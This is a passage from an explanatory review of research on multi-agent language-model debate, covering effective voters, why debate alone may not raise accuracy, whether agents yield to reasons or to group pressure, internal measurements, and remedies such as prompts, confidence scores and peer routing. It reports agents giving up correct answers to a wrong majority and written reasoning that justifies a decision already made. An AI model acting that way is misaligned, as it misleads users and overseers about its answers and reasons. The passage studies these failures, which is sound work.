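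The agents' scores would be correlated even without communication, because some questions are easier than others. Batra and colleagues therefore also calculated the effective number of voters on questions where the initial answers differed. After three rounds of debate on these questions, it was between 1.15 and 1.33, depending on the model, compared with 1.80 to 2.34 when the agents reflected alone. After twelve rounds, it had fallen to between 1.02 and 1.07 with debate, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.90, but was still between 1.70 and 2.10 with reflection.

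By that point, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting ones. On these disputed questions, 40% of Qwen's debating groups were unanimously wrong, compared with 21% of its reflecting groups. These two figures are uncertain because they come from only about 45 groups.

The effective number can be low even when debate has improved the answers. If agents always shared the best argument and all accepted it, their scores would be perfectly correlated and the group would be more accurate than before. The number measures how much a vote after the debate can add to one agent's answer, which after twelve rounds is almost nothing. Agreement among three agents at that point should therefore count about as much as a single answer. The initial answers contain more independent evidence, so it makes sense to record a vote on those too. Correlated errors also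 affect panels that never debate. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that panels of language model judges have far fewer effective votes than members.

### An argument that debate alone changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li explain these modest gains mathematically in *Debate or Vote* (2025). They argue that essentially all of the benefit of multi-agent debate comes from the vote. In their model, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale: it may rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same from round to round.

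As in the model of identity bias, the agent holds a number for each option. Suppose this number is 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the only wrong one, so the agent's belief in the correct answer is 60%. The agent reads responses from two peers with the same belief, and each response adds 1 to the number for the option it supports.

| Correct peers | Probability | Agent's new belief in the correct answer |
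|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6² = 36% | 5/7 = 71% |
| 1 | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% | 4/7 = 57% |
| 0 | 0.4² = 16% | 3/7 = 43% |

The average of the three new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%. The debate raises the agent's confidence in the right answer in some cases and lowers it in others, and these changes cancel out. A vote over the three initial answers, by contrast, would be right 64.8% of the time.

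The result depends on several assumptions. In the example, the peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent, which is reasonable for copies of one model but not for Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups. The agent also chooses answers in proportion to its beliefs. An agent that always picked the more popular option would turn the debate into a vote and gain accuracy on questions that most of its peers got right. Choi, Zhu and Li report that experiments support the martingale pattern, and extend the analysis to cases where the expected belief changes during the debate.

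*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes how criticism may improve the agents' answers early in a debate, while their errors are still fairly independent. Later, the answers improve less and the errors become more correlated, so voting helps less. This would explain why accuracy in some debates rises over the first few rounds and then falls.

Like Choi, Zhu and Li's proof about labels, the martingale result does not account for the quality of the arguments. If a sound argument for the right answer were twice as persuasive as an argument for the wrong one, a correct peer in the example would add 2 instead of 1. The three new beliefs would become 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and their weighted average would rise from 60% to 64.9%. Even then, after one round of debate, each agent would be only about as accurate as a simple vote over the initial answers.

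## Does an agent that yields weigh the reasons or follow the group?

Counting how often agents revise their answers can't show whether sound arguments persuade them more than unsound ones. Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing what the peers write, asking an agent for its answer before it has reasoned, and taking measurements inside the model.

### Bare answers and arguments

For first-round debates in which at least one peer disagreed with the agent, Batra and colleagues prepared four versions of the peers' messages: the full text, the final answers alone, the reasoning alone (the full text without the line stating the final answer), and no messages. The table shows how far each of the first three moved Qwen3.5-9B's adoption margin, in logits, compared with no messages. The last column is the effect of the reasoning alone divided by the sum of the effects of the reasoning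 alone and the answers alone.

| Questions | Answer alone | Reasoning alone | Full message | Share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.01 | 1.93 | 2.86 | 66% |
| Values | 0.60 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 70% |
| Safety | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.23 | 72% |
| All | 0.59 | 1.31 | 1.95 | 69% |

On average, a peer's bare answer multiplied the odds of that answer over the agent's own by 1.8, and the peer's reasoning multiplied them by 3.7. Reasoning accounted for 60% of the effect in Gemma-4-E4B and, on questions about values, 66% in Llama-3.1-8B. The separate effects of the answer and the reasoning add up to the full effect only in Qwen. Their sum is 0.69 logits too small in Llama and 0.43 logits too large in Gemma, so the shares are a rough guide for those two models.

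An argument usually reveals its conclusion even when its last line is removed. A peer that has split 1001 into 7, 11 and 13 and added them up to 31 has given its answer, even if it never writes "D". The reasoning-only messages therefore probably contained most of the information in the answer-only messages, plus an argument for the answer. The 69% is good evidence that adding an argument makes an answer more persuasive, but the agent may have found the longer message more convincing without following its logic.

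### A wrong answer with better and better support

Hao and colleagues tested this by keeping a wrong answer fixed and varying how a single peer supported it. The prompt listed the right answer as the agent's own previous one. The peer either gave only the wrong answer or added a claim that it was correct, generic text, or a plausible but false argument about the question. The generic text contained no reasons. In one example, the peer called the answer "a reasonable and appropriate choice" that fits the overall context.

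One of the false arguments is about GARCH, a common statistical model of the volatility of financial returns. According to the argument, the standard version captures the leverage effect, in which losses raise later volatility more than equal gains do. But the argument also includes the fact that the model uses past squared shocks, and squaring removes the difference between a loss and a gain. An agent that checked the argument could have found this flaw without any outside knowledge.

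The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, over 500 cases.

| What the peer gave | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer more often after a false argument than after generic text, by 9 to 25 percentage points, so what the peer wrote about the question mattered. But every argument in this test was false, so the agents that responded to them were responding to their plausibility. An agent that can't find the flaw in an argument may be right to give it some weight, but these results don't show whether the agents looked for one.

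The generic text is more revealing because it gives no reasons, so it should not persuade an agent that weighs them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the wrong answer 12 points less often after generic text than after the bare claim, which is sensible, since a peer that writes two paragraphs without giving a reason probably has none. GPT-4o adopted it 13 points more often, but the increase was only 2 points when Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison on 145 of the cases with different texts, while the false arguments still added 22. Length may also have contributed, since the generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the bare claim, and the false argument was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text.

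The percentages are far higher than we should expect in an ordinary debate, because Hao and colleagues chose the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had given up right answers after reading its peers' reasoning. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o had initially given the same answer that the peer now supported, although the prompt presented the right answer as its own. This may partly explain why GPT-4o looks so much more gullible than the other two models.

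In 487 cases in the real debates, GPT-4o agents switched to a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning. Of these switches, 146 went from a wrong answer to the right one, 166 from the right answer to a wrong one, and 175 from one wrong answer to another. Among the agents that had kept their answer until then, many more had the right answer than had a wrong answer that a peer could correct. About 15% of those with the right answer switched to a wrong one, while at least a quarter of those with a correctable wrong answer switched to the right one. The reasoning may therefore have favoured right answers somewhat, although agents with right answers also tended to have more peers who agreed with them.

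### Weak arguments and a sentence about agreement

None of these tests compares good and bad arguments for the same answer while varying the pressure from the group. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) come close. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 humanities questions that it had answered correctly and confidently on its own. Three other models then argued for the same wrong answer, either persuasively or with deliberately weak, almost nonsensical reasons. Some prompts ended with the statement that all three perspectives agreed. The table shows how often Llama gave up its correct answer.

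| | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence about agreement | 10% | 36% |
| With the sentence about agreement | 46% | 81% |

Better arguments raised the rate by 26 to 36 points. The closing sentence raised it by 35 to 45 points, although it added no new information, because Llama had just read three arguments for the wrong answer. The rate was higher for weak arguments with the sentence than for strong arguments without it. By the second test of re-evaluation, Llama was partly weighing reasons and partly following the group. However, some of the sentence's effect may come from repeating the wrong answer right before Llama had to choose, rather than from Llama following the group.

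The quality of the arguments hardly mattered when they appeared in a different place in the prompt. When the prompt presented them as Llama's own earlier messages, Llama gave in 93% of the time to weak arguments and 98% of the time to strong ones. When they appeared as the output of a software tool, the rates were nearly 100% for weak arguments and 98% for strong ones.

Du and colleagues suspected that agents are agreeable because of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models from four families before and after that training, and in 10 of 12 comparisons the models gave in at least as often before it as after. This makes the training a less likely explanation and fits better with the idea that a model partly continues the text in front of it. A text in which three speakers have chosen A tends to continue with A.

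### When does the agent settle on its new answer?

Agents in a debate usually write some reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning causes an agent to change its answer, the agent should still give its old answer when it has to answer immediately. Batra and colleagues took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed everything the agent had written, and checked which option the model rated most likely. They did the same for answers that agents had changed when reflecting without peers. The table shows how often the model already rated the new answer most likely before writing anything.

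| Model | Changes in debate | Changes under reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Agents may change their answers on different questions in the two conditions, so Batra and colleagues also compared the conditions on only those questions where agents changed their answers in both. The difference was still 41 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma, but only 16 for Llama.

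One of two further controls on Qwen filled the gap before the answer with repetitions of "Let me work through this carefully," because extra text gives a model more room to compute even if the text adds no information. The filler made little difference. With it, Qwen already favoured its new answer in 62.9% of answer changes in debate and 15.6% of those in reflection.

The other control inserted reasoning that Qwen had written about a different question. The two rates became 52.6% and 48.0%, so the gap shrank from 43 points to less than 5. Batra and colleagues conclude that unrelated reasoning does not preserve the effect. However, the gap shrank mainly because the rate for reflection more than doubled. Many of the questions have only two options, such as true or false, and an agent that had lost track of its old answer would favour the new one about half the time. The unrelated reasoning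 may have confused the model. If so, this control measures how easily a distraction disturbs an early preference, and has little bearing on when the preference forms.

### What an early decision implies

In roughly half to two thirds of the cases where an agent changes its answer during debate, its written reasoning can't be what first swayed it. The reasoning is probably more like a justification, and a reader of the transcript would be wrong to treat it as a record of how the agent changed its mind.

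But an agent that decides early may still have weighed its peers' reasons, because it has already read them by then and a model processes an argument while reading it. In the debate about the cube, the measurement would be the same whether agent 1 had followed the factorisation or deferred to a confident peer.

The new answer may also not be final at this point, since it counts as the model's choice even if it is only slightly more likely than the old one. In the remaining 35% to 52% of changes, the new answer became more likely than the old one only while the agent was writing. This fits the suggestion that some agents favour their own answer at first and abandon it while writing.

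Writing could in principle also bring an agent that leans towards a wrong peer back to its own answer. Batra and colleagues found that 97% to 99% of agents that kept their answer had favoured it from the start, so hardly any had leaned towards another answer and then returned. This is a weak test, however, because many of these agents presumably had no peer that disagreed with them.

### How a peer's message reaches the answer

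A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. Batra and colleagues blocked every later position from attending to the disagreeing peers' messages, and compared the result with replacing the messages with neutral filler. Blocking removed all of the peers' effect in Llama and Gemma (132% and 117%, because it moved the margin further than the filler did) and 80% of it in Qwen. Three quarters of Qwen's layers carry information forward in a running summary that the block doesn't affect, which probably accounts for the remaining effect.

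Blocking attention to the peers' messages only from the final position, where the model chooses its answer, removed 20% to 30% of their effect. Most of the influence therefore seems to enter earlier, while the model processes the text between those messages and the answer. As a check, Batra and colleagues instead blocked the final position's attention to an equally long stretch of the agent's own earlier response. This increased the peers' effect by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so the reduction doesn't come from blocking just any text.

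Kumarappan and Mujoo studied where in Llama's 32 layers its peers' answers influence its own. One of their questions asks what Kant considered good without qualification. When answering alone, Llama correctly chose "a good will", but after reading its peers' answers it chose "right action". They ran each question with and without peers, then copied the model's internal state from the run without peers into the other run, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 18 or later restored 96% of the lost probability of the right answer. Most of the peers' influence entered through attention between layers 14 and 18, and later layers added little.

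They also identified internal features that the peers' messages had changed and reset them to their usual values. From this and a related intervention, they conclude that pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning about the question rather than activating a separate tendency to agree. But this result can't distinguish persuasion from conformity, because an agent that had found a good objection to its old reasoning would presumably stop using that reasoning too.

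### Asking the agent

Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 cases in which an agent had apparently conformed. They asked the agent why it had chosen its answer, what it thought of the others' answers, and what it would choose if asked again.

| Model | Admitted conforming, would change | Admitted conforming, would keep | Denied conforming, would change | Denied conforming, would keep |
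|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 129 | 31 | 22 | 72 |
| Qwen2-72B | 1 | 6 | 31 | 222 |

Llama3-70B reported in 63% of its 254 cases that the group had influenced it, and Qwen2-72B did so in 3% of its 260. Weng and colleagues took up to five cases from each combination of 13 tasks and four protocols, so about a quarter should come from the Doubt protocol, where an agent that erred had rejected its peers' answer and could accurately deny conforming. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that Qwen2-72B was less open to influence or less honest.

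The admissions are no more reliable, because asking an agent why it gave an answer and what it would say next time invites it to doubt that answer, much as a request to reconsider does. When Llama3-70B made an admission and changed its answer, it may have been yielding again, this time to the interviewer. Neither model's account can be checked without an independent measure of why an answer changed.

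### Reading a premise that nobody stated

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the model for traces of the view that an agent had given up. They first tried to read the agent's original multiple-choice letter from its activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report, whatever they thought. The method ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. Because it missed a difference they knew was there, its failure to find the original letter in agents that gave in doesn't show whether those agents still held their original view.

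They then turned to facts that take two steps. To complete "The capital city of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Ni and Zou call the middle step the bridge. The agent first answers alone, and then three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentions Spain or Italy, so if the model still represents Spain when it writes "Rome", it must have worked out the country itself.

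Ni and Zou looked for the bridge with the Jacobian lens, which translates the activations at one layer into a ranking of the words the model is inclined to produce, allowing for what the later layers usually do. Their score was how often the bridge ranked in the top 100 of the model's 128,000 or more tokens, minus the same figure for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means that the model represented the bridge no more than the unrelated entity, and the maximum is 1. They tested only facts that the model knew, and fixed the main tests for each model before collecting its test data.

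In a second version of the experiment, the prompt replaced the agent's earlier answer with "(answer submitted)". The table shows how often agents gave in and the bridge scores of those that did.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, own answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
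| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When agents could see their own answer, those in three of the four models still represented the bridge after giving in, though only weakly in two of the models. With a stricter cut-off of the top 10 tokens, the score was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the others. All four models scored higher on the same questions when their peers agreed with them, so giving in weakened their representation of the bridge.

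The bridge appeared in all four models even when the agent's answer was hidden, so they must have computed it from the question rather than read it back from their own earlier words.

Qwen3.5-4B went from 8% to 89% even though the peers and their messages were exactly the same. The model had learned all these facts, yet it held on to them mostly when its own earlier answers were visible. An agent that weighed its peers' evidence against its own knowledge shouldn't need that reminder. Llama moved the other way, from 90% to 71%, so seeing its own answer doesn't affect every model the same way.

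### The same wrong answer with different reasons

Ni and Zou also had the peers give reasons. In one condition, the peers got the first step wrong (the Sagrada Familia is in Italy, and the capital of Italy is Rome). In another, they got the second step wrong (the Sagrada Familia is in Spain, and the capital of Spain is Rome). The number of peers and their answer stayed the same.

| Model | Answer alone | False first step | True first step, false second step |
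|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 49% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 52% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 97% | 8% |

Llama rejected the majority's answer 92% of the time when the reasons contained the true first step, although it looks like a pure follower in the first column, where the answer and the majority were the same. An agent that only counted votes would have given in equally often in all three conditions. But the most likely explanation is that a message mentioning Spain may bring Madrid to mind without Llama checking the argument. The messages also differed in length, and Ni and Zou had not planned this comparison in advance.

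### Why a represented premise is not a belief

The question mentions the Sagrada Familia, which a model may connect with Spain whatever it answers. Agents that gave in also represented the peers' bridge, with average scores of 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.21 in Gemma, compared with 0.03 or less in agents whose peers had only mentioned the wrong answer in passing. If representing a premise meant believing it, some of these agents would apparently believe two incompatible things. The peers' bridge may not even have been a premise, since most of the wrong answers in the test fitted several possible bridges and the model may just have associated them with one.

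A low score is just as hard to interpret. When a coordinator told agents what to say regardless of their belief, almost all complied, and the bridge score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models. An agent that has been told what to say may not work out its own answer. The agents had no reason to change their minds, so a missing bridge doesn't show that an agent was persuaded.

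Showing that the bridge can still produce the original answer would be better evidence. Ni and Zou added the bridge's direction to the activations of agents that had given in. The original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they added an unrelated entity. They liken these agents to people who comply in public without accepting in private. This is plausible for the smaller model, but the uncertainty ranges for the two directions touch in the larger one. Both models' figures also come from the injection strength that worked best. Adding the bridge had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the original answer itself worked in every model.

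If the activations held an agent's real opinion, a vote over them might be more accurate than a vote over the agents' stated answers. Ni and Zou tested this in free debates among three copies of each model. They counted the candidate answer that ranked highest inside each agent as its hidden vote. After one round of revision, the stated votes were right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, and the hidden votes 69% to 79%. Hidden votes did much better only in the later rounds of Qwen3.6-27B's debates, when the accuracy of its stated votes fell to between 30% and 44%. Those agents rarely switched to a peer's answer. Of the 648 that had been right after the first revision, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round, and only 2 adopted a peer's. Ni and Zou have no explanation for the drop.

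## Can a prompt make agents reject wrong answers and still accept right ones?

An agent that never changes its answer avoids harmful revisions but also misses beneficial ones. A remedy for conformity is of little use unless it reduces harmful revisions more than beneficial ones. Many remedies reduce harmful revisions, but few meet this condition.

### How stubbornness can look like success

The counts in the following table are invented. They describe 1,000 initial answers, of which 800 are right.

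| | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 120 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 760 |
| With a prompt that makes agents stubborn | 60 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 780 |
| With a prompt that makes agents selective | 60 of 800 | 76 of 200 | 816 |
| No revisions | 0 | 0 | 800 |

The stubborn prompt halves all revisions, both harmful ones and corrections, and raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. The drop in harmful revisions and the gain in accuracy could look like success on their own, but the agents would have been even more accurate if they had never revised. The selective prompt prevents as many harmful revisions and loses only 4 of the 80 corrections.

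If a prompt reduces beneficial and harmful revisions by the same proportion, it reduces the debate's net effect on accuracy by that proportion. Such a prompt can therefore shrink a loss (from 40 answers to 20 in the example) but can't turn it into a gain.

It helps to compare both the proportion and the number of harmful and beneficial revisions a prompt prevents. If it prevents 50% of harmful revisions and 40% of beneficial ones, the agents have become slightly more selective. But if only 200 of the 1,000 initial answers are right, and agents abandon right answers and correct wrong ones at the same rates as in the ordinary debate above, the prompt would preserve 15 right answers and prevent 128 corrections.

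### An independent persona

Weng and colleagues replaced the standard opening instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", with personas that encouraged independent thinking. They measured each model's independence rate, which is the share of answers it gets right alone that stay right under both Trust and Doubt. Llama3-70B's rate rose from 28.6% to 40.0%, and Qwen2-72B's rose by a similar amount, from 57.6% to 68.6%.

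This rate covers only questions that the agent answers correctly alone, so it can't fall when an agent refuses a correction. An agent that ignored its peers completely would score close to 100%. The conformity rates, which are more informative, fell under all four protocols, including Correct Guidance, where the rate is the share of wrong answers that turn into right ones. Weng and colleagues mark a lower rate there as better, although they point out that this kind of conformity can be useful.

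The rates may have fallen under every protocol because the personas made agents pay less attention to everything the other players had said. This would help even under Doubt, where the peers are right and the harm comes from the history. Better judgment could also explain the lower rates, but it should have led agents to accept more corrections under Correct Guidance, and they accepted fewer.

### Asking the agent to check its answer

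Weng and colleagues also asked agents to double-check their answers after giving them. This roughly halved Llama3-70B's error rates under Trust (from 44.4% to 22.8%) and Doubt (from 69.9% to 35.2%). Qwen2-72B's error rate under Trust instead rose from 30.5% to 45.0%, while its other three conformity rates fell.

Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose only after a history of five rounds in which the agent and its peers had agreed, so that history probably contributed to the rise. Weng and colleagues say the model tends to drop its original answer after reflection and side with the majority, but that tendency alone should also have raised its conformity rates under Correct and Wrong Guidance.

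Some of Llama3-70B's improvement may be unrelated to its peers. BenchForm normally requires an answer without written reasoning, and a request to double-check allows the agent to reason first. Asking for the same check without peers would show how much of the improvement comes from this added reasoning.

But written reasoning does not guarantee a better answer. In one interview, Weng and colleagues asked Llama3-70B why it had rejected its peers' correct answer to a puzzle about three people swapping presents. The model traced the swaps and correctly found that Claire ends up with the purple present, the same answer all six peers had given. It then wrote that their answer seemed incorrect and that next time it would choose the black ball.

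Qu and colleagues tested two similar prompts on four small models and measured revisions both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. With one prompt, agents thought step by step before their initial answer and again after reading their peers' answers. With the other, they gave both answers as usual, then reflected on the whole conversation, including whether their peers' responses should influence them. The table shows the combined results for groups in which all six peers agreed. It includes groups in which one peer had a title, so the first row differs slightly from the earlier figures.

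| Prompt | Harmful revisions, all peers wrong | Beneficial revisions, all peers right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Step by step | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning prevented 43% of the harmful revisions and 38% of the beneficial ones. Reflection prevented 36% and 37%, respectively. These results are very close to those of the invented stubborn prompt. When peers were divided, step-by-step reasoning did even worse, because it still reduced beneficial revisions but no longer reduced harmful ones.

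The step-by-step result may slightly understate how well the prompt works. Agents also reasoned before their initial answers, so the questions they still got wrong may have been harder ones, where mistakes are harder to correct. Qu and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that the agent's own reasoning stays in the prompt and the agent may keep following it whether or not it is sound. When all six peers were right, agents with a wrong initial answer kept it 50.3% of the time, up from 27.4% without step-by-step reasoning.

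Reflection was slightly selective. Agents took back 41% of the harmful revisions they had made when all their peers were wrong, but only 28% of the beneficial ones made when all their peers were right. Judging from the totals, new mistakes cancelled this advantage. Some agents gave up right answers they had kept until then, and others switched from a right answer they had taken from their peers to a wrong answer different from their initial one.

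### Changing only for a concrete reason

Hao and colleagues used a stricter instruction, close to the anti-conformity mode of *FREE-MAD*. They told GPT-4o agents to re-evaluate the question independently, then change their answer only if they could identify a concrete reason why it was wrong or incomplete and why the alternative was better.

In one test, Hao and colleagues gave this instruction only to agents that had started with the right answer and kept it after reflecting without peers. Among the fifth of these agents with the highest predicted risk of giving in, the instruction cut harmful revisions from 52.7% to 39.1% and raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. But because every agent started with the right answer, an order never to change answers would have produced 100% accuracy. Hao and colleagues describe the test as a check of the mechanism, since nobody knows during a real debate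 which answers are right.

They then tried to choose the agents without knowing the right answers. They predicted which agents would switch to a peer's answer from nine pieces of information, such as how many peers agreed with the agent and the probability the model had given its own answer. Given one agent that switched and one that didn't, the method assigned the higher risk to the first 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It was much worse at picking out agents that switched from a right answer to a wrong one, where the figure was 66%.

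In the 1,040 cases with the highest predicted risk of switching (the top 20%), 15 fewer agents switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one with the new instruction, 22 fewer switched from a wrong answer to a peer's right one, and 57 fewer switched between two wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to +2.0. The difference between 15 and 22 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction preserved the beneficial switches.

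Its clearest effect was on switches from one wrong answer to another. Preventing these switches doesn't correct any answers, but it may keep agents disagreeing when they would otherwise have all agreed on a wrong answer.

This was a hard test for the instruction, because the agents saw their peers' answers without any reasons. An agent that can't find the right answer alone has little to examine in that case. Under the instruction, agents were also not supposed to treat their peers' answers as sufficient evidence if their own reasoning didn't support those answers. This rule is often too strict, because agreement among several reliable and independent peers can itself be a good reason to switch.

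Hiding which agent gave each answer may be more selective than any of these instructions, since in most of Choi and colleagues' tests it reduced harmful revisions more than beneficial ones.

### Telling agents how sure their peers are

None of these prompts tells an agent anything new about the question or about the reliability of its peers' answers. Confidence scores could supply such information. Suppose an agent is right with a probability of 60%, and a peer with a different answer is right with a probability of 80%. If they err independently and their wrong answers spread evenly over the options, the peer's answer is

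$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.2} = 2.7$$

times as likely to be right as the agent's. But if the peer is overconfident, and is really right only 55% of the time when it reports 80%, the ratio drops to 0.8 and the agent should keep its answer.

Models are often overconfident in their wrong answers. In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 99.5 out of 100 when its initial answer was right and 97.2 when it was wrong. The probabilities that the model gave to its chosen answers were only a little more useful for telling the two apart, averaging 91.7% for right answers and 87.1% for wrong ones.

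In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini debate with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each message included a confidence score from 0 to 100, which was either the agent's own estimate or a figure calculated from the probabilities of the words in its answer. Lin and Hooi adjusted these scores before showing them to other agents.

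To adjust the scores, they first collected answers to separate questions and checked how often each model was right at each level of confidence. One of their methods, Platt scaling, turns a raw score $s$ into

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As+B)}},$$

with $A$ and $B$ chosen to fit those results. If $A$ were 4 and $B$ were −3.2, for example, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.65 and one of 0.80 would become 0.50.

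With a positive $A$, the adjustment never changes which of a model's answers scores highest, so it can't correct for a model that is equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Its main use is to make scores from different models comparable. Copies of one model would share the same $A$ and $B$, so in a debate between them the adjustment would never change which agent looks most confident.

Group accuracy was 2.9 to 4.8 percentage points higher with adjusted self-reported confidence scores than without scores, across two pairs of models and four sets of questions. Some of that gain comes from a change in how disagreements between the two agents were settled. Lin and Hooi chose an answer at random when there were no scores, but took the more confident agent's answer when there were.

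Measuring the accuracy of each agent's own final answer avoids this problem. The table shows this accuracy for GPT-4o-mini's partners. BIGGSM and MATH contain maths problems, and the other two sets mix many subjects.

| Partner and questions | Alone | Debate without scores | Debate with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 82.0% | 76.7% | 83.1% |
| Llama, BIG-Bench Hard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
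| Llama, MATH | 53.4% | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| Llama, BIGGSM | 53.4% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| Phi, MMLU | 78.2% | 80.4% | 83.8% |
| Phi, BIG-Bench Hard | 70.9% | 71.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi, MATH | 73.0% | 77.1% | 78.4% |
| Phi, BIGGSM | 76.0% | 69.0% | 73.8% |

Scores improved the final answers in every row. In two rows, debate without scores had left the model less accurate than it was alone. Scores more than made up for this loss for Llama on MMLU and recovered about two thirds of it for Phi on BIGGSM.

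Accuracy reflects only the net effect of good and bad revisions, so the gains could come from fewer bad revisions, more good ones, or both. Lin and Hooi also counted "corrections", meaning questions on which at least one agent was wrong at first but the final answer was right. These became about 20% more common when GPT-4o-mini debated with Phi on MMLU. But this count also rises when an agent with the right answer keeps it, so it doesn't separate accepting right answers from rejecting wrong ones.

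On the corrected MMLU questions, the agent that was right had been more confident at the start. When Phi corrected GPT-4o-mini, for example, Phi's average confidence score was 81.0 and GPT-4o-mini's was 71.6. But these scores come only from debates in which the right answer won. A confident agent with a wrong answer may be just as persuasive, so we'd also need the scores from debates in which the wrong answer won to know whether confidence helped agents tell right answers from wrong ones.

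### Choosing which peers an agent reads

An experimenter can also control whose messages reach an agent. DEAR, the method proposed in *Group Perspective Matters*, does this with two small neural networks and leaves the language models unchanged.

After each round, a program compares the conclusions and the reasoning of every pair of agents. The average of the two comparisons is their similarity $e_{ij}$, a number from 0 to 1. For $V$ agents, DEAR then calculates

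$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{V + \sum_{k \neq i} e_{ik}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_{k \neq i} e_{ik}}.$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s tendency to consult agent $j$, and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s uncertainty. If agent 1 in a group of three has a similarity of 0.9 to agent 2 and 0.5 to agent 3, its tendencies to consult them are 0.20 and 0.11 respectively, and its uncertainty is 0.68.

One network uses these numbers to select which peers each agent will read in the next round, and the other uses them to set how random each agent's word choice is. The researchers trained both networks on questions with known answers, rewarding them when the group's final answer was right. After training, the networks run on new questions without being given the right answer.

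Similarity doesn't show which agent is right. But the networks also receive each agent's identity, and each agent has a fixed persona, such as "Careful Reader" or "Eliminative Reasoner". The networks may therefore have learned which personas to rely on, as well as which patterns of disagreement tend to end well.

In one printed example, the agents had to say how many loops a physics diagram contained, given that the estimate of its size included the factor $1/(4\pi)^6$. Each loop contributes $1/(4\pi)^2$, so the answer is three. Agent 1 answered correctly, but the other two took the exponent as the number of loops and answered six. In the next round, the selection network passed everyone's messages to agents 2 and 3 but none to agent 1. Agent 3 identified the mistake and switched to three, and agent 2 did the same a round later.

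The isolation protected agent 1 from a wrong majority. If agent 1 had been wrong and the others right, the isolation would have kept agent 1 from reading their correct answers for a round. A single debate can't show how often the network gets this choice right.

*Group Perspective Matters* measures how often agents in the minority switch to the majority's answer. The harmful rate is the share of right minority answers that change to the majority's wrong answer in the next round, and the beneficial rate is the share of wrong minority answers that change to the majority's right answer. The table compares DEAR with standard debate and two other methods, all using Qwen3-8B. DMAD gives the agents different perspectives, and CortexDebate uses the models' confidence to decide whose answers each agent reads. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions.

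| Method | MATH-500: harmful | Beneficial | Accuracy | TruthfulQA: harmful | Beneficial | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 51.4% | 73.9% | 76.3% | 41.7% | 79.3% | 68.8% |
| DMAD | 70.8% | 66.4% | 78.8% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 72.0% |
| CortexDebate | 23.3% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 20.8% | 68.3% | 70.8% |
| DEAR | 18.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 18.3% | 86.7% | 80.8% |

DEAR made agents more selective on both sets of questions. Harmful revisions fell by more than half, and beneficial ones became more common. The same pattern appeared on two other sets. No other remedy in this section has such good results for both kinds of revision.

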